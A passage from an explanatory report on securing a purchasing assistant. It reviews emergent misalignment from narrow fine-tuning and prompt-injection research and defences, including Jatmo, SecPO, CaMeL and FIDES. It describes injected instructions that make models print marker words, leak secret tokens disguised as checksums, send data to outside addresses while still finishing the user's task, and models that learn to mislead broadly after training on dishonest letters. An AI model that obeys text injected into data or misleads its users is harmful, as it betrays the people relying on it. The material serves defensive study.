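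*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also varied from question to question and that the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly repaired a misaligned model, but most of this apparent repair disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

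Stopping the training early often prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% or more of the task after 8 of 40 steps.

Training the manufacturer's assistant on honest bid comparisons is unlikely to make it hostile. The risk is higher if the training data includes dishonest work, such as old letters in which buyers invented rival offers to push a price down. A model trained on these might learn to mislead people more generally, including the buyers themselves. The manufacturer should remove such letters, stop training once the assistant does its job well enough, and test it on questions unrelated to purchasing, since a test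 that covers only bids would miss the effect.

### The case for small specialised models

A specialised model may be the better choice for other reasons, even if it isn't as narrow as it looks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, argues for building agents mostly from small models. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion weights.

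They start from how agents work. An agent divides a job into steps, and most steps are repetitive and narrow, such as pulling a date out of a document or filling in a form for a tool. Long prompts and strict software then confine a large general model to a small part of what it can do. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained for that part would be good enough and would have several advantages:

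- Running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less in time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.
- Fine-tuning takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so a developer can correct a fault overnight.
- The model can run locally and offline, which gives its owner more control over the data.
- Training on a single output format reduces the errors that occur when other software has to read the output.
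- Developers can find faults faster in a system made of small, separate parts.

One proposal is to reserve large models for open conversation and general reasoning. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends a similar division, but also gives large models safety-critical judgement and very long documents.

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an existing agent to small models. The developer records the agent's requests and responses, removes sensitive data, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. For the bid assistant, this would mean keeping a large log of prompts full of confidential prices, and removing the prices might also remove what the model needs to learn.

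The main objection to small models is that a large model understands language better and will therefore beat a small one of the same generation even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make the small model reliable enough, and that a well-designed agent gives it only simple steps. Critics also argue that a large shared service can be cheaper per request because its machines are always busy, while a company's own small model often sits idle. Belcak and colleagues accept that this may be true in some cases. The cost argument matters less behind an air gap, where the company can't use a shared outside service and has to buy its own hardware, and a smaller model needs less of it.

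The evidence on quality is mixed. Michaud and colleagues would like to see more narrow AI but concede that the most competent systems in any field are currently general ones. Gungor and colleagues cite one comparison on computer security in which GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro consistently beat smaller models, and another in which small fine-tuned models sometimes matched or beat larger general ones.

The researchers' own tests included Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B specialised in security. Its advantage over the general Llama depended on the benchmark. On 100 questions from one benchmark, it scored 88% and the general Llama scored 70%. On 100 questions from another, both scored 83%.

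After fine-tuning on at most 850 questions, all six models scored between 93% and 100% on these tests, including a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that had started at about 55%. This supports the claim that a small general model can quickly learn a narrow job. It is weaker evidence that the models learned much about security, because so few examples can hardly teach a whole field. They may have learned how such questions are usually written and which answers tend to be correct. If the manufacturer tests a fine-tuned assistant only on old bids that resemble its training examples, the assistant could score just as well and still mishandle bids from a supplier that writes them differently.

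## Whether specialised models resist prompt injection

A specialised model seems naturally resistant to prompt injection, because an attacker can't redirect a model that can perform only one task. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports a 2022 study of GPT-3 and other models of that time, argues that a model must be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it. On this argument, a model trained only to translate would treat an injected command as more text to translate.

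Most specialised models are unlike the hypothetical translation model. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning a general model, which keeps most of its abilities, including following instructions. The argument that specialised models resist prompt injection is more plausible for a base model that is then trained on only one task.

### How Jatmo works

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a method in *Jatmo*. They argue that prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and because instruction tuning (further training on pairs of instructions and responses) teaches the model to obey instructions wherever they appear.

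An ordinary application joins the developer's instruction *P* to a document *D* and sends both to a general model *M*. Jatmo replaces this with a model *F* that receives only the document:

M(P + D) becomes F(D)

To train *F*, the developer collects a few hundred harmless documents. A general model, called the teacher, receives each document with the instruction and produces an output, Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ). This is safe because no attacker wrote these documents. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on the pairs of documents and outputs, leaving out the instruction. The resulting model does the task without an instruction, much as a parameterised query keeps the command separate from the visitor's input. A developer who has no suitable documents can use another model to generate them, preferably from one real example.

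Piet and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model. They trained a separate model for each of seven tasks, including translation, summarising product reviews and spotting toxic comments. With 400 or fewer examples per task, quality was at most 2% below the teacher's.

They then hid instructions at the start, middle or end of the test documents, telling the model to output only the word "HACKED". Ten of the attack texts came from a public contest, and the researchers wrote three more for each task. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. (The first version of the paper by Piet and colleagues, with six tasks, gave over 90% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.)

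This is a large difference, but the researchers had picked the ten contest texts for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and nobody had adapted them to Jatmo. The scoring also counted an attack as failed if the output contained anything besides "HACKED". This probably hid few partial successes, because a manual check of 3,900 attacked news summaries found only four.

### A later test with other attacks

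Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the method with different models and attacks. They fine-tuned three small, now dated base models to summarise beauty-product reviews in groups of three. GPT-3.5 wrote the 1,500 summaries used for training. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already instruction-tuned, on the same data.

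The attacks came from HouYi, a framework that combines normal task content, a separator and an injected instruction, then recombines the versions that work. Each model received 72 prompts with an injected instruction to add "pwned" to the end of its summary and 72 with an instruction to reveal the current date. ROUGE-L, in the table below, measures how closely a summary's wording matches the reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

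| Model | ROUGE-L | Added "pwned" | Revealed the date | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.29 | 13.80% | 5.55% | 9.68% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.43 | 26.38% | 23.61% | 25.00% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.33 | 16.66% | 5.55% | 11.11% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Jatmo still helped a great deal, but an attack that works one time in ten is a serious problem for a manufacturer whose bidders can practise their attacks beforehand. Part of the gap between these results and the original 0.5% comes from the scoring. A normal summary with "pwned" at the end counted as a successful attack here, and so did any response to the second attack that contained something like a date, even if the date came from a review.

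GPT-3.5-Turbo, in the last row, had the same narrow fine-tuning as the other models but followed every injected instruction. Piet and colleagues had predicted that the method would not work on an instruction-tuned model, because such a model can already interpret many different tasks. A supplier who fine-tunes a general chat model on purchasing documents therefore can't use Jatmo's results as evidence that the model is safe.

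Suri and McCrae attribute the remaining failures to what base models learn before fine-tuning. The training text includes programming forums, how-to guides and tutorials, where a request is often followed by someone carrying it out, so the models sometimes obeyed words such as "append", "ignore" and "rewrite". They also occasionally followed instructions in other languages or in a mixture of languages. Words such as "python" or "script" often made a model write code instead of the summary. The researchers based these observations on reading the outputs and did not test each cause separately.

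### What base models already know about instructions

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) provides more direct evidence against Jatmo's premise. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a single task, such as writing poems from titles or solving school maths problems, and then gave it many other kinds of instructions. Another model compared its responses with those of a normally instruction-tuned Llama, so a score of 50% would mean equal quality.

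The untouched base model won 2.4% of these comparisons. After further training only on poems it won 22.9%, and after further training only on maths it won 23.7%. Models further trained only on code or poems still wrote biographies and recipes when asked. Hewitt and colleagues got 24.4% without any further training, by adding three hand-written rules to the base model. The rules made it more likely to stop as the response grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Evidently, the base model already had most of what it needed to follow instructions, and almost any small change was enough to make it do so.

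The exception was a model trained on chess games, which won only 2.1% of comparisons because it responded to nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect it did so because chess games begin in so few ways. Business tasks with free text are more like the poems than the chess games.

Llama 2's developers may have mixed instructions into its original training text, which would make these results less surprising. But the researchers found similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any. Including instructions in the original training text is becoming common, so a current base model may be a worse starting point for Jatmo than davinci-002 was.

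These experiments did not test prompt injection, since the instruction stood alone in place of the usual poem title or maths problem. The models kept to their trained task when the input closely resembled the training examples. A bid with one hostile sentence still closely resembles a bid, which may be why the Jatmo models ignored most injections even if they could have followed them. This would also fit the one attack that worked on Jatmo's review summariser, because the injected text was considerably longer than the reviews around it. A bidder who attaches ten pages that look nothing like a bid might therefore be more likely to succeed than one who hides a single line. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a narrowly tuned model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

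### The claimed trade-off between quality and safety

Suri and McCrae also conclude that models which write better summaries are easier to hijack. In their table, the models rank in the same order by ROUGE-L as by attack success. If this were a general rule, the manufacturer would have to accept worse summaries to make its assistant harder to hijack.

The evidence for such a rule is thin. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its score of 0.88 partly measures how closely its summaries resemble its own writing. It is also the only model in the test with instruction tuning, which explains its 100% without any trade-off. Excluding GPT-3.5 leaves three models, which would line up in this order by chance one time in six. Two of them are practically tied on safety, with 14 and 16 successful attacks out of 144.

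The original Jatmo results also contradict a strict trade-off between quality and resistance to prompt injection. On the three classification tasks, Piet and colleagues measured quality against the correct answers in public datasets, so the teacher model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gained no advantage from its style. The Jatmo models' quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and none of the attacks worked.

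Specialised models can resist some injections, because a model can't carry out an instruction it doesn't understand. But this is no use to a buyer, who needs the model to understand bids. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections on web pages and found that some success rates were low only because the raw pages were too long for some models, which failed before producing any usable output. A test of a small specialised model should therefore report how often it completes its normal task as well as how often attacks succeed.

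### Smaller models and hijacking

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found the opposite pattern among general models, where the weakest were the easiest to hijack. They gave an agent a secret token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted address, and asked it to summarise a web page written by an attacker. The table shows how often the agent leaked the token, first under ten kinds of plainly worded attack and then under versions of one of them that made the leak look like a routine step.

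| Model | Plainly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |

In one of the reworded attacks, the page described the token as a checksum that every summary had to include. GPT-4o, which had ignored the plain request to send the token, added it every time. The attack's success depended heavily on its wording, with rates ranging from 0% to 100% across five paraphrases. An attacker who tried three of the five would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

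More capable models were better at ignoring obvious attacks, but a model that ignored all of them still had little protection against a more careful attack. All three models date from 2024, and they differ in training as well as size. Three other open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, leaked the token in 10% to 26% of plain attacks. Rewording the attacks raised the rate to 86.2% for Gemma 2 9B but hardly changed it for Mistral 7B.

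Comparisons within one family of models isolate the effect of size better, but their results are inconsistent. In a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, larger Llama and Gemma models resisted injection better than smaller ones, while larger Qwen models resisted it worse, though they point out that the smallest Qwen was also the newest. GPT-5-Nano, a small relative of GPT-5, followed injected instructions in 8.4% of runs, about a third of GPT-5's rate. Across the models they plotted, scores on a broad knowledge test had only a weak correlation with attack success (−0.28).

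The developer's training methods seem to affect resistance to prompt injection more than model size does. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights and 42.5% of the time against a quantised version with 14 billion. The rate was only 27.1% for another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B, which did the normal task about as well and is close in size to the smaller Qwen model.

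Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested attacks that tried to make a model drop its task and print a marker word. They succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% with the much newer GPT-4.1 mini, 68% with GPT-4o mini and never with Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest hosted models also do well, but a manufacturer can't download them to run on an isolated network.

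Training a model on a professional field isn't enough to protect it. In the cybercrime test by Gungor and colleagues, the security model Foundation-Sec-8B gave harmful responses to 75% of the requests, compared with 5% for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call these requests prompt injection, but the attacker was the one typing them, so the test measured whether the models refused harmful requests. The security model's technical report describes it as a base model, so it may never have learned to refuse. A developer who chooses a base model because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions also gives up the safety training that usually accompanies instruction training.

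### Training a general model to resist injection

Another approach is to keep the general model and train it to ignore instructions in data. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare their new method with Meta-SecAlign, which they regard as the best earlier defence of this kind. Both methods need the application to put trusted instructions and untrusted data into separately labelled messages. For the bid assistant, the surrounding software would label every bid as untrusted.

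The training examples are ordinary requests with a document, into which the researchers insert a second, injected request. Each example comes with a wanted response *y_w*, which does what the user asked, and an unwanted response *y_l*, which does what the injection asked. For a model π and an input *x*, the preference for the wanted response is

g(π, x) = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

Training then reduces

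L = −log σ(β [g(π, attacked input) − g(π₀, reference input)])

where π₀ is the original model, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Meta-SecAlign uses the attacked input as the reference input. SecPO uses the same input without the attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model's preference for the safe response is −20 on the attacked input, because it tends to obey the injection, and +30 on the clean one. Partway through training, the new model finds both responses equally likely on the attacked input, so its preference is 0. Under Meta-SecAlign, σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13, so further training changes the model little. Under SecPO, σ(0.1 × −30) = 0.05 and the loss is about 3, so training continues to change the model substantially. The losses differ because Meta-SecAlign measures improvement over an insecure model, while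 SecPO measures how close the new model is to treating the attacked input as if the attack were not there.

Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one model proposed eight versions of the injection in each of 30 rounds, and another judged how well they worked. The model in training then learned from the best of the 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer open-weight model.

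The table shows attack success rates. In the adaptive search, the attacker could try up to 800 versions of each attack, and the attack counted as successful if any version worked. The trained attacker is a model that learned from its successes against the defended model and then had ten tries per case.

| Test | Model | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
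| Fixed attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive search | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Trained attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Fixed attacks | Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive search | Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Trained attacker | Qwen3.6-27B | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive search on agents with tools | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

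Tests with fixed attacks don't distinguish the two defences, but adaptive attacks show that Meta-SecAlign barely works against a persistent attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences, including Meta-SecAlign, and likewise concluded that fixed attacks overstate protection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had already found that two earlier methods of this type, StruQ and SecAlign, left models vulnerable to known attacks and considerably less useful in general. Google's experience, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), suggests a reason for this vulnerability. Hand-written attacks cover too few cases, so a model trained on them may not resist others.

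Jatmo's figure of under 0.5% also comes from fixed attacks, and the 72 prompts in the later test were a far weaker search than 800 tailored attempts per case. How well a Jatmo model would withstand such a search is unknown, and Meta-SecAlign's jump from 1.8% to 89.1% is a good reason not to assume an answer.

On Llama, training on the new method's stronger attacks reduced the success rate of the adaptive search from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new loss function reduced it to 12.3%. Average scores on six tests of normal ability hardly changed. The two models ended up almost equally resistant to the search, although one has more than three times as many weights as the other, which again suggests that training matters more than size.

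For the bid assistant, the most useful result concerns injections that are close to the user's own request. A bidder's injection asking for a better ranking would be of this kind, because it concerns the same decision as the buyer's question. In one test case, the user asked for a diagnosis and the injected text asked for a plausible but wrong one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against the SecPO version of Qwen and 55.1% against the Meta-SecAlign version. These were fixed attacks, so a bidder who tried out injections beforehand might succeed more often.

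Most of the attacks that still worked were disguised as a necessary step in the job. One attack, for example, put a claim in a project's instruction file that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote code with weak cryptography, and the model wrote it. A made-up purchasing policy in a bid would be the same kind of attack. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on office-style tasks, the model also finished the user's real task, so the user might have noticed nothing.

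Rahman and Kim's test of SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B shows that a defence can work in its own test and fail in a different one. SecAlign blocked a simple instruction to print a phrase in all 20 attempts. But when the model worked as an agent, reworded requests for a secret token still succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for an undefended set-up. Results varied too much between runs to show that SecAlign made the attacks more successful, but it clearly left the agent vulnerable.

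A hardened general model is probably the better choice for most of the manufacturer's work, because buyers ask the assistant different questions every day and Jatmo needs a new model for every instruction. Chen and colleagues have released their models, and an 8-bit version of the Qwen model runs on one consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. That version blocked every fixed attack in two agent tests, but they report no tests with adaptive attacks on it. They also trained and tested both models without step-by-step reasoning, which many current models use for harder tasks. Jatmo could still suit a step that never changes, such as summarising each bid's delivery terms, if the manufacturer can find a good enough base model.

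### What a fixed set of labels can and can't prevent

A classifier for delivery terms might have four labels: "meets the deadline", "misses the deadline", "no date given" and "unclear". Even an attacker with complete control of it could send very little information through one answer.

The limit of log₂ *k* bits on a message through a guard also applies to an answer from a classifier with *k* labels. If *X* is a secret in the model's input and *Y* is the label, the limit follows from the label's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is:

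I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂ k

The entropy of an answer is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each label. It is highest when all labels are equally likely. With four labels, that gives 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, so one answer can at most narrow the secret to a quarter of its possible values. This limit doesn't depend on the sophistication of the attack or the size of the model.

The two-bit limit applies to each answer, so seven answers could reveal the manufacturer's 14-bit price ceiling. The attacker would have to see all seven labels, and the ceiling would have to be in the classifier's input each time. Even two bits can be damaging if the secret is small. A single label could reveal whether the ceiling is above €40, which may be all a bidder needs.

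The surrounding software can easily break this limit by passing on more than the label. If it adds a confidence score with 1,000 possible values, there are 4,000 possible answers, so each answer can carry almost 12 bits, which is nearly enough to encode the whole price. A free-text field for the model's reasons would remove any useful limit.

Structured output isn't necessarily limited to a fixed set of labels. In *Automated Extraction of Records of Processing Activities (RoPA) Using Hybrid RAG*, To, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for privacy records that can run on local models and accepts a model's output only if it fits a set JSON format. The system blocked all eight prompt injections they tried. They rightly call this a proof of concept, because eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. The format also has fields for ordinary text,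 such as the purpose of the data processing, where an attacker could put a false statement or a secret without breaking any rule.

Even a perfect limit on leakage would not protect the integrity of the output. The bidder in the delivery example wants the output "meets the deadline", which is already on the list of allowed outputs. Piet and colleagues note that checking a model's output has the same weakness, because an attacker can ask for an answer that is valid but wrong. Their tests of Jatmo did not measure such attacks. Three of the seven tasks were classification tasks, and an attack on them counted as successful only if the model printed "HACKED", so an attack that turned a negative review into a positive one would have counted as a failure.

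*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) shows that prompt injection can work even when a model is restricted to making a choice. The models ranked documents, in some tests by choosing between two at a time, and the attacker put text into the documents to change the choice. The manufacturer's choice between two bids is a very similar task. Although such a choice carries only one bit, one type of attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights. Another type succeeded 75.29% of the time against that model and only 3.34% of the time against the next larger one. In most other settings, the larger models were easier to manipulate.

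These rankers were general models that could follow an injected instruction. A small classifier trained only on delivery terms might not follow one, but it can still misclassify a bid. Piet and colleagues say Jatmo is not designed to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs worded to cause a mistake. A bidder could promise on-time delivery in the first paragraph and, nine pages later, make the promise depend on an impossible condition. The bidder could also lie about the date, in which case even a perfect classifier would output "meets the deadline".

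## Combining isolation with restricted components

A classifier with a few labels can't do the bid assistant's whole job, because the assistant also has to look up past prices and draft letters. The manufacturer can instead divide the job among several components and isolate them from one another, much as the air gap isolates the whole system from the internet. Two sets of rules from 1970s military computing help decide where to divide the job.

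### Rules for secret data and untrusted data

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote their rules for the US Department of Defense to keep information secret. Every document and every program has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A program may read documents at or below its own level but write only to documents at or above it. A program that can read secret documents therefore can't copy secret data into an unclassified one.

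Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity and reverses the directions. A program may not read data that is less trustworthy than itself or write to data that is more trustworthy, so untrusted data can't flow to a higher trust level. A milder version lets the program read untrusted data but lowers the program's level when it does. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues apply this version to agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Once a model has read untrusted text, its output may no longer authorise an important action.

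The original bid assistant breaks both sets of rules. Suppose each piece of data carries two labels, one for secrecy and one for trust. The price files are secret and trusted. A bid is untrusted, and it counts as public in this simple scheme because the supplier already knows what it contains. Anything computed from both takes the worse label of each kind:

(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

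The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's output came from which part of its prompt, so the whole output is labelled both secret and untrusted. It may not go to the supplier because it is secret, and it may not decide who wins the contract because it is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer scheme, in which the secrecy label can list the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if each supplier's bid is readable only by that supplier and the buyers, then only the buyers may read a text based on bids from suppliers A and B, so a letter to A must not draw on B's bid.

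Labels of this kind tend to become more restrictive over time. Under an early military scheme, an unclassified dictionary became secret as soon as someone writing a secret report looked up a word in it. An assistant with one long conversation has the same problem. Once it has read a bid and a price file, everything it writes is labelled both secret and untrusted. The solution is to use separate components that each read only one kind of data.

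### A planner that never reads the bids

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as VAR1, which the privileged model can use without reading the output.

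Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to confirm that a bid has arrived. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the contact address from the bid, then directs the software to send a confirmation to VAR1, the placeholder for that address. If the bid contains an instruction to email the price files to a rival, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no access to the files or an email tool. The privileged model does have the email tool, but it doesn't receive the instruction.

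The bidder can still change the address. The quarantined model might return a different one, and the software would send the email there. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them.

### CaMeL step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, adds labels to protect that data. For the buyer's request, its planning model might write this program:

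```
bid = read_file("bid_017.pdf")
address = ask_reader("Find the contact address", bid)
send_email(address, "We have received your bid.")
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program, in a restricted form of Python, from the buyer's request and a description of the tools. Nobody has opened the bid yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. Only the interpreter can call the tools.
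3. On the second line, the interpreter passes the bid to the quarantined model and stores the result as `address`.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Because `address` came from the bid, it carries the bid's labels, and so does anything the program later computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

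If the manufacturer's policy accepts only recipients from the buyer's request or the supplier register, the interpreter blocks the third line. It would do so even if the address were correct, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. A better program would take the address from the register. A second policy could block any email that would send confidential prices to someone who is not on the list of permitted readers.

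This protection doesn't require either model to recognise an attack. It does require correct labels, sensible policies and an interpreter without serious bugs.

### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so an isolated server with a fixed number of graphics processors could handle far fewer requests.

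The loss is greater with a weaker planning model. In a September 2026 test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program didn't do what the user wanted. A policy blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks.

CaMeL does worst when the agent has to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind, in which the agent also has to follow useful instructions from third parties. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, cites AgentDyn's figures, which show that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model tested and that none of the attacks succeeded. Because CaMeL completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent. Missing policies may explain part of the failure. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own run on these tasks because CaMeL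 needs extensive policies for each set of tasks.

Connecting several agents protected by CaMeL can also make them vulnerable to prompt injection again. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this text as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages and treats every request as coming from a trusted user. That agent's planning model followed the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

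The remedy is to give each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter then rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the two channels. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than the design itself.

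On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for nearby dates and the program continued with the wrong figures.

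CaMeL's label tracking can also miss influence through a branch the program doesn't take, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus*. For example, a program might set `approved` to true and change it to false only if the quarantined model finds a defect in the bid. If the bidder hides the defect, the program skips the change, and `approved` keeps its trusted label even though the bidder determined its value.

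Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, one of which leaks data through errors that an attacker triggers. An air gap helps against this channel because a bidder outside the building can't watch for those errors.

It is still uncertain how well such systems withstand a determined attacker, because most tests use fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools, tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. They ran a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor, much as an isolated organisation might. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and attacks written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the researchers tried only one hand-written type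 of adaptive attack. Tests in real use are also scarce. Zhou and colleagues' review of hosted services found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

### FIDES and the value of a yes or no

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and see any result that doesn't worsen the conversation's labels. FIDES hides other results in variables.

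The planning model can then have an isolated model examine a hidden result and answer in a fixed format. FIDES records the format as part of the label, because a yes or no carries much less information than free text. A policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted email to influence the next step but block a paragraph from doing so.

For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The isolated model outputs "yes". The planning model receives only this word, then requests the date, time and participants in fixed fields, which go straight into the calendar tool. A hostile email could create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the agent delete the mailbox.

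Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack. The "checks" are policies that block tool calls with the wrong labels.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
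| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but with checks, none succeeded against either. So the checks provide the security, and the variables recover some of the usefulness that the checks take away. The travel tasks are an exception. Many of their tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so the ordinary agent loses nothing from the checks, while GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. A better model, OpenAI's o1, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

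Many of the blocked tasks were blocked for good reason. In the banking set, several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is behaviour an attacker could exploit.

The test was easier than real use in one way. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues warn that a user may paste an outsider's text into a request, and that the text then counts as trusted. They also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

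### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent for a limited purpose. They start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement with current models.

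| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result | Programmers must foresee every action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email | The agent can't react to what it reads |
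| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and outputs a fixed format, and a program or another model combines the results | Misrepresent its own document | The task must divide neatly by document |
| Dual model | The planning model uses untrusted results only by name | Change the values behind the names | The planning model works blind |
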